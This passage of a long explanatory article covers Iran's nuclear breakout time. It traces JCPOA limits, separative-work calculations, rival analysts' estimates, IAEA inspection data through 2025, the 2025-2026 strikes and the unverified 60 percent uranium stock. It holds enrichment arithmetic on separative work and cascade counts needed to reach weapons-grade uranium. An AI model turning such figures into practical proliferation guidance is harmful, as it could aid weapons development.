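| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 10,200 | 5,060 IR-1s | 10 years |
| LEU stock | 7.6 tonnes of hexafluoride, plus oxide | 300 kg of hexafluoride, or the equivalent | 15 years |
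| Highest enrichment allowed | 5 percent, under the interim deal | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz only | 15 years |

The 300 kg cap covered uranium in any chemical form except finished reactor fuel, so Iran could not get around it by turning uranium hexafluoride gas into powder. The deal also barred Iran for 15 years from building a plant to convert fuel back into hexafluoride.

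In his US Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) expected about 5,000 IR-1s to produce roughly 100 kg of enriched hexafluoride a month. To stay under the cap, Iran would have to keep diluting this material or selling it abroad, or stop production. If Iran kept a month's output, its breakout time would fall by about three weeks, because it would already have done that part of the enrichment. Gambill cited an earlier warning from Albright that a breakout might begin with a faked fault at a conversion plant or a delayed shipment.

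Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed, roughly half of them idle. The deal let it keep 6,104 in place, with 5,060 at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow, an underground site where uranium was banned. The other 13,400 or so went into storage at Natanz under IAEA seals. Iran could take one out only to replace a broken machine, with inspectors watching, and could make no new IR-1 centrifuges until the number in storage fell below 500.

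The deal also limited research on advanced centrifuges, which could have shortened the breakout time. About 1,000 of the stored centrifuges were IR-2ms, a second-generation model with three to five times the enrichment capacity of an IR-1. The American summary of the April 2015 framework required research to remain consistent with a one-year breakout time for ten years, but Common Dreams' *Iran Won Upfront Sanctions Relief, Potential Snags* (2015) noted that the detailed terms were still unpublished or unsettled. In the final text, Iran agreed to dismantle its 164-machine test cascades. It could keep testing small numbers of advanced centrifuges with uranium, as long as it did not accumulate the enriched product.

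### Rebuilding the twelve months

The American calculation is secret, but the SWU formula gives a result close to its one-year estimate. Making a significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. If each of the 5,060 centrifuges does one SWU a year, the plant needs nearly 13 months.

Iran could start partly from the 300 kg of 3.67 percent enriched uranium hexafluoride that the deal permits, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. A significant quantity requires 840 kg of uranium at that enrichment, so the stock is enough for 24 percent of one. Enriching the stock the rest of the way takes about 350 SWU, and making the other 76 percent from natural uranium takes about 4,060. The total is about 4,400 SWU, or ten and a half months of work.

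The same arithmetic shows how much each limit contributed to the longer breakout time. In mid-2015 Iran had about 10,200 centrifuges running and enough LEU for six bombs, so the formula gives a breakout time of about seven weeks. Cutting only the centrifuges, to 5,060, would have raised this to three and a half months, and cutting only the LEU, to 300 kg, would have raised it to just over five. The LEU limit therefore contributed more than the centrifuge limit, although the centrifuge count got much of the attention.

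The formula's ten and a half months is shorter than the official twelve because a real plant would waste some of its capacity. Samore explains that the official estimate is based on the IR-1's observed performance, which is far below its theoretical capacity, and on the existing cascades, which Iran had not arranged for making HEU. Iran would need time to convert them or to run the uranium through them repeatedly. In Glaser's simulation of a similar plant, unmodified cascades fed with natural uranium produced only about half of what the formula predicts. With the same shortfall at Natanz, a breakout would take about 19 months. The simulation used a different centrifuge and may exaggerate the loss, but it shows that twelve months was not an especially long estimate for a plant that Iran left unchanged.

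Albright, the government's most prominent technical critic, independently reached about the same one-year estimate under the deal's terms. His group, ISIS, worked with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia to model about 6,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of hexafluoride at 3.5 percent. The mean breakout time was 12 to 14 months and the minimum was 11 to 12 months. The formula gives only about nine months for that many machines, so the model must include substantial losses.

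### Rival estimates and their assumptions

Several analysts thought a breakout would not follow those assumptions. Heinonen and Henderson suspected the IR-1 performed better than the US government assumed. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued in a New York Times article, *The Iran Deal's Fatal Flaw* (2015), that Iran would use its stored centrifuges, start from more highly enriched uranium and build a smaller bomb. Albright also calculated the effect of reinstalling stored centrifuges.

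| Estimate | Breakout time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 12 months or more | 5,060 IR-1s at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, 300 kg of LEU hexafluoride, no stored IR-2ms |
| Albright, deal limits only | 12 to 14 months | about 6,000 IR-1s, 300 kg of LEU hexafluoride |
| Albright, IR-1s reinstalled | 9 to 10 months | two cascades a month |
| Heinonen and Henderson | 7 to 8 months | IR-1s at 1.3 SWU a year |
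| Albright, IR-2ms reinstalled first | 6 to 7 months | two cascades a month, 4 SWU a year per IR-2m |
| Kuperman | about 3 months | 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium per bomb, some uranium at nearly 20 percent, stored machines reinstalled |

Heinonen and Henderson took their higher output from Salehi's remark in August 2014 that IR-1s in practice yielded "less than 2 SWUs". They assumed that he was counting the weight of hexafluoride, which makes the figure about 1.3 SWU by weight of uranium alone. His remark is a weak basis for the estimate because "less than 2" is an upper limit, and the IAEA's data showed that the machines reached 1 SWU or slightly more only occasionally. Iran's own figure in the talks was 0.66 SWU.

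Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author helped write the American factsheet on the interim deal, considers it unlikely that Iran had been holding its centrifuges back, which would have made past production understate their capacity. Iran had wanted to build up a large stock of LEU quickly and present the world with a fait accompli, so it had every reason to run its machines as well as it could.

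Heinonen and Henderson also warned that the research cascades at Natanz could provide 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year and would reduce breakout time to eight months if Iran kept them. The final deal removed the large advanced cascades, which resolved most of this concern.

### The stored centrifuges

Kuperman called the assumption that Iran would leave its spare centrifuges in storage "laughable", and the most important of the administration's errors. "In a real-world breakout, Iran would race, not crawl, to the bomb", he wrote. The official estimates did treat idle machines inconsistently. According to Samore, the pre-deal estimate of two to three months assumed that Iran would use every installed centrifuge, including those not running. The twelve-month estimate under the deal assumed that the same machines, once in storage, would stay there.

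Graham Allison and Gary Samore replied in *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* (Belfer Center, 2015) that Iran would need weeks or even months to reassemble and repair the stored machines, and that inspectors would catch it immediately, both when it opened the storage and when it began installing them. Kuperman answered in *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, also published by the Belfer Center, that his article was about an open breakout, in which Iran would expect to be seen. He was right on this point, because early detection gives other governments more of the breakout time in which to act but does not make the breakout take longer.

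The time needed to reinstall centrifuges is a better objection. Brookings points out that Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year, or about 15 a day. Carelessly installed centrifuges tend to break. Moniz told the Senate that reinstalling everything would take two to three years, and another of the six powers estimated that Iran could install at most two cascades a month.

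At the other extreme, a later Belfer Center policy brief described as plausible Salehi's warning that Iran could put all the dismantled machines back to work in 45 days. That would mean some 300 a day, about 20 times the earlier pace. Reconnecting finished centrifuges should be quicker than building and installing new ones, and Gambill noted that North Korea had reversed similar disabling measures at its plants faster than experts expected. Albright also found that the deal let Iran leave much of the gas feed and withdrawal equipment in place at Natanz. But nothing in Iran's record supports a rate as high as 300 a day.

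Albright's own estimates assumed that Iran would add two cascades a month. Adding only IR-1s at that rate would shorten the breakout time to nine or ten months, a reduction he did not consider significant given the other uncertainties. If Iran installed its IR-2ms first, it could nearly double its capacity in three months and break out in six or seven months, which Albright considered a real conflict with the official claim. Iran had never operated the six IR-2m cascades at its main plant, but it had run an IR-2m cascade at its pilot plant for several years.

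Brookings considers destroying the spare centrifuges a mistake, even though it would have prevented Iran from reinstalling them to shorten its breakout time. Iran would then have demanded factories to make replacements for broken IR-1s, and a legal centrifuge industry would have made a secret one harder to find.

### The assumption that matters most

In the calculation Kuperman published in July 2015, the stored centrifuges made the smallest difference. Assuming that a bomb needs half as much uranium cut the breakout time from twelve months to six. Using about a sixth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent cut it to four, and reinstalling centrifuges cut it to three. The size of the centrifuges' effect depends on the order of these steps, because a four-month breakout leaves little time to reinstall them. On the same assumptions, the original article put Iran's breakout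 time before the deal at a little under two months, so the deal would have added only about one month.

The deal's final text came out eight days after Kuperman's reply and largely removed the uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent from the dispute. Iran had to turn this uranium into fuel plates, send it abroad or dilute it before receiving sanctions relief.

The table below applies the SWU formula to the deal's limits and changes one assumption at a time. The results leave out the losses of a real plant, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

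| Change in assumptions | Breakout time by the formula |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months |
| Centrifuges do 0.66 SWU a year | 16 months |
| Centrifuges do 1.3 SWU a year | 8 months |
| Stored IR-1s return at two cascades a month | 8.5 months |
| Stored IR-2ms return first, at the same rate | 6.5 months |
| All stored machines return within 45 days | 3 months |
| 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per bomb | 7 months |
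| 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium per bomb | under 4 months |

The estimated breakout time depends most on the assumed amount of uranium in the bomb, unless Iran could in fact reinstall all the removed equipment in 45 days. Kuperman understated the effect of the bomb's uranium content. The permitted LEU yields nearly 7 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which is a quarter of a significant quantity but half of a 13 kg bomb. For the smaller bomb, Iran would therefore have to make only about 6 kg from natural uranium, which is the slower step.

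Kuperman took the 13 kg from a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which gave it as the amount needed by a country with "low technical capability". Kuperman could fairly object to treating the significant quantity as a minimum. But Allison and Samore reported a consensus among experts that a first bomb would require more material than an expert would use. Brookings adds that a government taking such a risk would want to be sure that its one device worked. The Wisconsin Project's figure of 20 kg, which includes processing losses, is between 13 kg and the significant quantity and gives a breakout time of about seven months.

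Even an analyst who knows the exact number and output of Iran's centrifuges and the size of its uranium stock can estimate a breakout time of either four months or ten months, depending on how much enriched uranium they assume a bomb requires.

### What would happen after the tenth year

The JCPOA's limits were due to expire in stages. The cap on centrifuges lasted ten years and the cap on LEU fifteen. Beasley and Mehvar observe that breakout time did not directly determine the expiry dates. In April 2015 Obama acknowledged that by years 13 to 15, when Iran would have advanced centrifuges, breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero".

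The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated the dates from the public text. From the end of year 8, Iran could build 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, initially without their rotors. The Center assumed that these had 5 and 17 times the output of an IR-1, so each year's production equalled 4,400 IR-1s. Five years of production would raise Iran's capacity to the equivalent of about 27,000 IR-1s and cut breakout time from twelve months to about ten weeks by year 13. By year 16, with the cap on LEU gone, breakout would take less than three weeks.

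This calculation assumed that Iran could start using the new machines as it built them. The actual schedule was in an unpublished enrichment plan that the Associated Press obtained in July 2016. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), by the Institute for Science and International Security, describes it. Under the plan, Iran could run 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges by the end of year 13, but only one full cascade each of the IR-6 and IR-8. The Institute estimated the total enrichment capacity at 14,567 SWU a year, about three times the capacity in the first ten years, and divided twelve months by three to get a breakout time of four months.

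The four-month estimate is longer than the Bipartisan Policy Center's ten weeks but shorter than the six months that American and European officials had given Albright in 2015. It also contradicts the Arms Control Association, which had written that capacity would stay constant and breakout time would stay above twelve months through year 13. The plan had capacity rising steadily from the start of year 11. The Institute acknowledged that simple scaling might underestimate the breakout time, and Iran's advanced centrifuges might not have worked well. Moniz doubted they would be ready within ten years.

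Estimates for year 15 varied more. Samore's guide reports that some experts expected a breakout time of a few months, about the same as before the deal, and others a few weeks. After year 15, the deal would no longer limit how much LEU Iran could hold or how highly it could enrich uranium. Iran intended to reach an enrichment capacity of 100,000 SWU a year, enough to turn reactor-grade uranium into a bomb's worth in five days, so Albright expected the breakout time to fall to a few days. Nobody could test these forecasts, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year.

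### Closing the plutonium route

The deal restricted plutonium more tightly and for longer. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that would use natural uranium fuel and heavy water, a form of water that absorbs few neutrons. The reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year, though Iran had no plant to separate it.

Iran agreed to fill the reactor's core with concrete and rebuild the reactor with foreign help, using a new design with half the power and fuel enriched to 3.67 percent. Samore estimates that the new reactor would produce just over 1 kg of plutonium a year, compared with 6 to 8 kg for the original design. At that rate, producing a significant quantity would take about seven years. The Arms Control Association estimates more than four years, which implies that it counted roughly 4 kg as enough for a bomb.

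Iran would also send the used fuel abroad for as long as the reactor operated. For 15 years it could not reprocess fuel, do research on reprocessing or build another heavy-water reactor. The power reactor at Bushehr produced far more plutonium, about 200 kg a year, but Russia supplied its fuel and took it back after use.

To make a bomb from plutonium, Iran would therefore have had to keep the used fuel in the country, build a separation plant and either run the new reactor for years or convert it back. Samore's team estimated that conversion alone would take one and a half to two and a half years and that inspectors would see it. After 15 years, the bans on reprocessing and heavy-water reactors would become statements of Iran's intentions, but Iran would still need years to build the plants.

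### Whether one bomb is the right yardstick

All these estimates cover only the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon, which people on both sides of the debate criticised. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that a single untested bomb might fail and would also have to get past missile defences, while testing it would leave Iran with none. Gambill, a critic of the deal, made the same point and added that even two or three bombs might not be enough, since two North Korean tests in a row had failed. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts and how to prevent them, calculated that needing two bombs would double the breakout time. Greg Thielmann of the Arms Control Association proposed measuring "effective breakout", which the USIP's *Iran's Effective Breakout* defines as the time to build a credible arsenal.

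Kuperman replied that the administration had itself chosen the one-bomb measure by repeatedly promising to extend breakout time to a year, and could hardly reject it when someone else's estimate was lower. He also described how Iran might benefit from having enough material for only one bomb. It could expel inspectors and, three months later, announce that it had a weapon and would use it against anyone who attacked its plants. Other governments could not be sure whether it was bluffing, and meanwhile it would keep enriching uranium for more bombs. The Bipartisan Policy Center similarly expected other countries to treat Iran as a nuclear power once it had the material.

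The deal's apparent effect also depends on how many bombs are considered. In mid-2015 Iran had enough LEU for six bombs, so by the formula it could have made material for two in three and a half months. Under the deal, the permitted LEU would help only with the first bomb, and Iran would have to make material for the second entirely from natural uranium. With 5,060 centrifuges, material for both would take about 23 months, though the real figure would be lower because Iran could reinstall many of its stored machines in that time. Even so, a government that wanted several bombs would have lost more from the deal than the one-bomb estimates suggest, because it had given up most of its enriched uranium.

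## What inspectors measured in Iran from 2016 to 2026

For five years after the JCPOA took effect in January 2016, IAEA inspectors monitored Iran's enrichment plants under both Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement and the deal's extra rules. Their regular reports gave analysts measured values for many of the inputs to breakout estimates that experts had argued about in 2015. Iran stopped applying the extra rules in February 2021, and since June 2025 it has not let inspectors into any enrichment plant. Between the deal's first years and June 2025, published estimates of Iran's breakout time fell from about twelve months to less than a week.

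### From inspection records to breakout times

Inspectors record how many centrifuges of each type Iran has installed, how much uranium it holds at each enrichment level and how much it produces between visits. Analysts use the production figures to estimate enrichment capacity, and the stock figures to calculate how much more separative work the uranium would need to reach weapons grade.

In June 2020, Iran was running more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred advanced ones. It held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 percent. Producing one significant quantity takes about 840 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent and another 1,460 SWU of enrichment. At 0.8 to 1 SWU a year each, the IR-1s alone would take three to three and a half months to do that enrichment.

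The Arms Control Association gave a range of three to six months. Some of the stock was less enriched than this calculation assumes. Inspection reports also could not show how quickly Iran would reconfigure its cascades, how many centrifuges would break or how much uranium it would waste. The output of the IR-1 was fairly well known by then, but Iran's newer models had no comparable record. The New York Times had reported that the US government kept its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions.

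### From twelve months to less than a week

The table covers the estimates from Iran's last months of full compliance to just before the June 2025 strikes. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the official estimates for 2022 and 2025.

| Date | Enriched uranium | Centrifuges | Breakout time | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
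| January 2019 | within the deal's 300 kg cap | 5,060 IR-1s | about 12 months | Dan Coats, US Director of National Intelligence |
| June 2020 | 1,088 kg at 2 to 4.5 percent | more than 6,100 IR-1s, several hundred advanced | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | no figure given | no figure given | as little as one week | State Department official |
| June 2022 | 43.1 kg at 60 percent, plus less enriched stocks | no figure given | zero | Albright and Burkhard |
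| February 2023 | more than one significant quantity at 60 percent | no figure given | about 12 days | Colin Kahl, US under secretary of defense |
| May 2025 | 440.9 kg at 60 percent and 184.1 kg at 20 percent (June figures) | no figure given | probably less than one week | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

The June 2022 estimate of zero uses a different definition of breakout. *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) counts 60 percent enriched uranium as usable in a nuclear explosive without further enrichment. Iran's 43.1 kg of this material contained nearly 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity, so its breakout time by this definition was zero. American officials were estimating the time to make weapons-grade uranium, which still required a little more enrichment.

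The official estimates also rose from one week to twelve days while Iran's stock was growing. The two officials probably made different assumptions, since nothing suggests that Iran had become slower.

Once Iran had 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a very small plant could enrich it to weapons grade. Albright and Burkhard thought a few advanced cascades could do this within a few weeks, and the SWU formula gives a similar time. This last step takes about 114 SWU, so three cascades of 170 centrifuges, with each centrifuge producing 6 SWU a year, would need two weeks. Six such cascades would need one week.

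After 2022 the estimated time to produce enough HEU for one bomb could hardly fall any further, but Iran's position kept changing. Albright and Burkhard calculated that Iran could have enough HEU for two weapons within a month of starting a breakout, three after 1.5 months, four after 2.75 months and five after six months. Each additional weapon's worth would take longer because Iran would exhaust its most enriched uranium and have to start from less enriched uranium, and eventually from natural uranium.

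By June 2025 Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had grown tenfold, to more than ten significant quantities. If each took a week to enrich to weapons grade, Iran could have had five at weapons grade in little over a month. Most of this change would not have appeared in estimates of the time to the first bomb alone.

### How the assumptions of 2015 held up

Analysts disagreed in 2015 about how quickly Iran could install centrifuges, and the later inspection record helps settle the question. Matthew Sharp compared the two periods in *Coming Up Short*, a May 2026 post in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity. The post is unsigned, but its author mentions writing a recent Foreign Affairs article with Nate Swanson, and Sharp was Swanson's co-author.

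For 2015, Sharp assumed an installation rate of two cascades a month, as Albright had. For 2025, Sharp used a rate of nearly six a month, taken from IAEA reports. At about 170 centrifuges per cascade, six cascades a month is 34 centrifuges a day, about twice Iran's pace in 2012 and 2013. At that rate, Iran could have reinstalled all 13,400 centrifuges that the deal put into storage in about 13 months. Energy secretary Moniz had told the Senate it would take two to three years. To do it in 45 days, as Salehi threatened, Iran would still have needed a rate nine times faster than any that inspectors observed.

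The newer centrifuges also worked well. Sharp estimated that each IR-6, one of Iran's advanced models, produced about 6 SWU a year, based on IAEA figures for two cascades enriching uranium to 60 percent. The Bipartisan Policy Center had assumed slightly less, five times the output of an IR-1. Sharp and Swanson's *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026) likewise describes Iran's best centrifuges in June 2025 as roughly six times as efficient as those of 2015.

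Two cascades are a small sample, and average performance in a large plant can fall far below what a few machines achieve, as it did with the IR-1. Still, by 2025 Iran was using the advanced models to enrich uranium most of the way to bomb grade. Moniz had doubted that they would be ready within ten years, but for much of that time Iran developed them without the deal's limits on research.

Iran began producing 60 percent enriched uranium in April 2021, within days of announcing that it would. The official one-year estimate had allowed extra time for raising the enrichment level. Iran's experience suggests that this step adds little delay for a country with a stock of low-enriched uranium and cascades of advanced centrifuges. It does not show how long 5,060 IR-1s would have needed to make enough material for a bomb mostly from natural uranium, because Iran never tried this and instead exceeded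 the deal's limits gradually over several years.

State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that returning to the deal's limits would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not back to a full year, because of what Iran had learned from running more sophisticated centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former official at the US National Intelligence Council, said in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines in a breakout. The Arms Control Association's *The Art of a New Iranian Nuclear Deal in 2025* lists Iran's experiments with cascade designs among the activities that have permanently changed the risk.

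### Three years without a breakout

From 2022 to June 2025, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within days or weeks, but inspectors never found a stock enriched to 90 percent. The highest enrichment they found was 83.7 percent, in particles sampled at the underground Fordow plant in early 2023. Iran attributed these particles to unintended fluctuations.

Other evidence also did not point to a decision to build a bomb. A public US intelligence assessment in 2025 concluded that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that the agency had no information in June 2025 indicating a structured weapons programme.

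Experts explain Iran's restraint in different ways. According to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), American intelligence believed that Iran was satisfied with being close to a bomb, which it hoped would deter Israel and the United States. *Negotiating On Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes the extra enrichment, which Iran had offered to reverse, as a response to the American withdrawal from the deal. Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance during the first year of breaches. Albright and Burkhard were much more suspicious, citing the IAEA's finding that Iran had undeclared nuclear material and arguing that only very severe pressure would stop it from building weapons.

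All of these explanations fit the same uranium measurements. The three years show that a breakout time near zero is a poor predictor of whether or when a country will break out. They show less about what Iran would have done if nobody had been watching, because a leader considering 90 percent enrichment had to expect that inspectors might discover it and that Israel or the United States might attack.

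IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched uranium every month. By 2025 the estimated breakout time had fallen to less than a week, so Iran could in principle have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb between two monthly checks. American and IAEA officials had said they were confident they would detect a breakout, but even prompt detection would have left other governments only days to respond.

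### The strikes and the missing uranium

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters, 2026). According to PISM, Israel also killed an estimated 14 nuclear scientists and hit other sites that might have been useful for making a weapon.

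American assessments of the damage differed widely. President Trump called Iran's nuclear capabilities "totally obliterated". According to PISM, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could restore them in three to four months, while the CIA concluded that Iran would need at least 12 to 24 months to build its first warhead. Some outside experts estimated eight to 12 months. These figures are hard to compare because restoring an enrichment capability and finishing a warhead are different tasks.

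The war that began on 28 February 2026 did less damage to the enrichment plants. PISM found that in the war's first month the United States and Israel struck the Natanz site only twice and avoided further damage to Fordow and Isfahan. Sharp and Swanson wrote in May that the war had "barely touched" Iran's nuclear capabilities. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) confirms that the war hit some nuclear facilities. The Congressional Research Service still considers the war's effect on Iran's ability to make weapons unclear.

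Stanford CDDRL's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* argues that the two air campaigns set Iran's nuclear facilities back only temporarily, because Iran has shown it can rebuild quickly. The best evidence of how quickly it can rebuild its enrichment capacity comes from before June 2025, when its centrifuge factories were in better condition. American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enriching uranium.

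The fate of the 60 percent uranium matters more than the state of the old plants. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Nobody has verified the figure since. Grossi said in March 2026 that more than half of the stock was at Isfahan, where Iran stored enriched material in a tunnel complex. Much of the rest is probably at Natanz and Fordow, and his comments suggested that the containers there were damaged or under rubble.

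Inspectors had to turn to commercial satellite images. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, and activity at Natanz and Fordow. According to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), the agency could not determine what the activity at Natanz and Fordow was for. PISM concluded from images of Isfahan and Natanz that Iran had not yet recovered the uranium and seemed in no hurry to do so. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to dig it out.

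Iran later collapsed tunnels and mined access points to make the uranium harder to reach, according to a CNN report cited in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). American intelligence sources said this would complicate any attempt to remove or destroy the uranium and could help Iran claim it had no access to the material. The blocked tunnels would also slow Iran's recovery of the uranium, but nobody outside Iran can say by how much, or whether Iran had moved any of it first.

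### The position in November 2026

The IAEA sent its member states a confidential report on 13 November 2026. The agency still had no information about the state of the bombed plants or the highly enriched uranium, and it asked Iran to provide it and let inspectors return. The agency also singled out the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which no inspector has ever visited.

Iran declared an enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but had to cancel when the bombing started. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnel complex, though a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown. The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, and Iran has not provided the design plans. If the diplomats are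 right, an enrichment plant of unknown size may be in the same tunnels as more than half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent.

Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep inspection data confidential. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran nevertheless reaffirmed its commitment to safeguards once conditions allowed. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities at least once. In the three months before the November report, they inspected only the Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent.

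The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2026. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Security Council action as unlikely because Russia and China, which opposed the resolution, can veto it. Later that month, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

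When the board met again on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had been without "continuity of knowledge" about the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Measurements, seals and camera records no longer connect one inspection to the next, so inspectors cannot rely on their old figures and would have to find and measure the material again. The four governments cited Grossi's view that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. In September, Iran's ambassador had called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". By early December Iran had still not agreed to let inspectors back into them.

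### Why the calculation needs inspectors

No outsider now knows how many working centrifuges Iran has or which uranium it could feed into them. IAEA monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing largely ended in 2021, so even in early 2025, before the strikes, inspectors could count the machines installed at declared plants but not those in storage elsewhere. Lawyers, Guns & Money suggests that even Iranian officials may not know the condition of their facilities.

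The table uses the SWU formula to estimate how long it would take to produce one significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment in a few scenarios. It assumes cascades of 170 centrifuges that each do 6 SWU a year and leaves out the time to recover buried uranium or build a new plant.

| Working cascades | Starting from 60 percent uranium | Starting from 3.67 percent uranium | Starting from natural uranium |
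|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 weeks | 17 months | more than 5 years |
| Six | 1 week | 3 months | 10 to 11 months |

Iran's breakout time could be as short as a week or longer than five years, and the lack of inspections leaves all six possibilities open. The estimate depends most on whether Iran can reach its 60 percent enriched uranium. If it can, one surviving cascade could make a bomb's worth in six weeks, so an analyst would have to account for every cascade. A single cascade would be almost useless for a breakout if Iran had no enriched uranium to start with.

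Satellite images can show that a building is in ruins or that trucks are visiting a tunnel, but not how enriched the uranium inside is or how fast a centrifuge is working. Intelligence agencies may know more than they publish. Before the strikes, the US government thought Iran was more likely to break out at secret plants than at the declared plants that inspectors visited. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production.

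### Breakout from no centrifuges and no uranium

In the spring 2026 talks, the United States and Iran discussed a ban on enrichment for some period and the removal of Iran's enriched uranium. Sharp estimated in a post that if such a deal left Iran with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium, a breakout would take about six to seven months, well short of the year that the JCPOA had provided.

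Sharp described the calculation as a cartoon model. It assumes a bomb needs 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. In the model, Iran first enriches natural uranium to 3.67 percent, then enriches that to 90 percent in a single stage that leaves tails at 1.5 percent. The first stage must produce about 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, which takes 4.7 SWU per kilogram, or 4,700 SWU in total. The second stage takes about 1,000 SWU.

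Sharp first tested the model on the 2015 deal. Iran starts with an enrichment capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and adds two cascades of IR-1s a month. It has the full 1,000 kg after seven months and needs almost two more months to finish enriching it. Reconfiguring the cascades brings the total close to a year.

Sharp then changed only the new centrifuges, assuming that Iran could add six cascades a month of machines that each do 6 SWU a year. Breakout time fell to four to five months. Removing the original 5,000 SWU of capacity and all the enriched uranium added only about two months, which gives the six to seven months.

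Better centrifuges and faster installation both contribute to this result. The table repeats the month-by-month calculation from a standing start for different combinations of the two. It leaves out reconfiguration time, so the last figure is lower than Sharp's.

| Output per centrifuge | Cascades installed per month | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SWU a year | 2 | 21 months |
| 1 SWU a year | 6 | 12 months |
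| 6 SWU a year | 2 | 9 months |
| 6 SWU a year | 6 | 5 months |

With the centrifuges and installation rate that analysts assumed in 2015, a ban on all enrichment would have given almost two years of warning. Capacity that Iran added each month would keep working in every later month, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the time:

W ≈ ½ · r · t²

Here W is the separative work done, r is the rate at which Iran adds capacity, and t is the time since it began. The time needed is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of r. If Iran installed centrifuges at half the 2025 rate, the five months would become about seven, and at a quarter of the rate, about ten. Sharp's conclusion does not depend on Iran matching its best pace.

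This estimate depends on Iran having centrifuges to install. Installing six cascades a month for five months would take about 5,100. Sharp acknowledged that in 2025 Iran may have drawn on a stockpile instead of making new machines as needed, and that nobody outside Iran knows how much of it remains. The strikes damaged the factories, and a shortage of raw materials could also slow production. If Iran has no spare centrifuges and can make fewer than six cascades' worth a month, breakout would take longer. Sharp also noted that the model overestimates breakout time in one way, because it counts new cascades only from the month after Iran installs them.

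The calculation also assumes that Iran has a plant with room for thousands of centrifuges, a power supply, and equipment for handling uranium gas. After the strikes, Iran might have to repair or build one first. That would lengthen a breakout that began with the decision to build, but Iran could do some of the work earlier and in secret.

Sharp thought that a negotiator would need to be very sure what centrifuges and factories Iran had left before relying on these delays. An agreement could reduce the uncertainty by requiring Iran to destroy its spare centrifuges and let inspectors verify their destruction, but leaked accounts of the talks did not mention such terms. The JCPOA had detailed rules on centrifuge manufacturing, which Lawyers, Guns & Money suggests negotiators could update.

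## Intelligence estimates and past programmes on the time from material to weapon

A breakout ends with about 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium, normally in a gaseous compound with fluorine. The country must then turn it into metal, build an explosive device around the metal and, if it wants to threaten distant targets, make the device small enough for a missile. There is no formula for calculating how long these steps take. The evidence is estimates by intelligence agencies, mostly about Iran, and the records of the few countries that have built a first bomb.

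### Why weapon work is easier to hide

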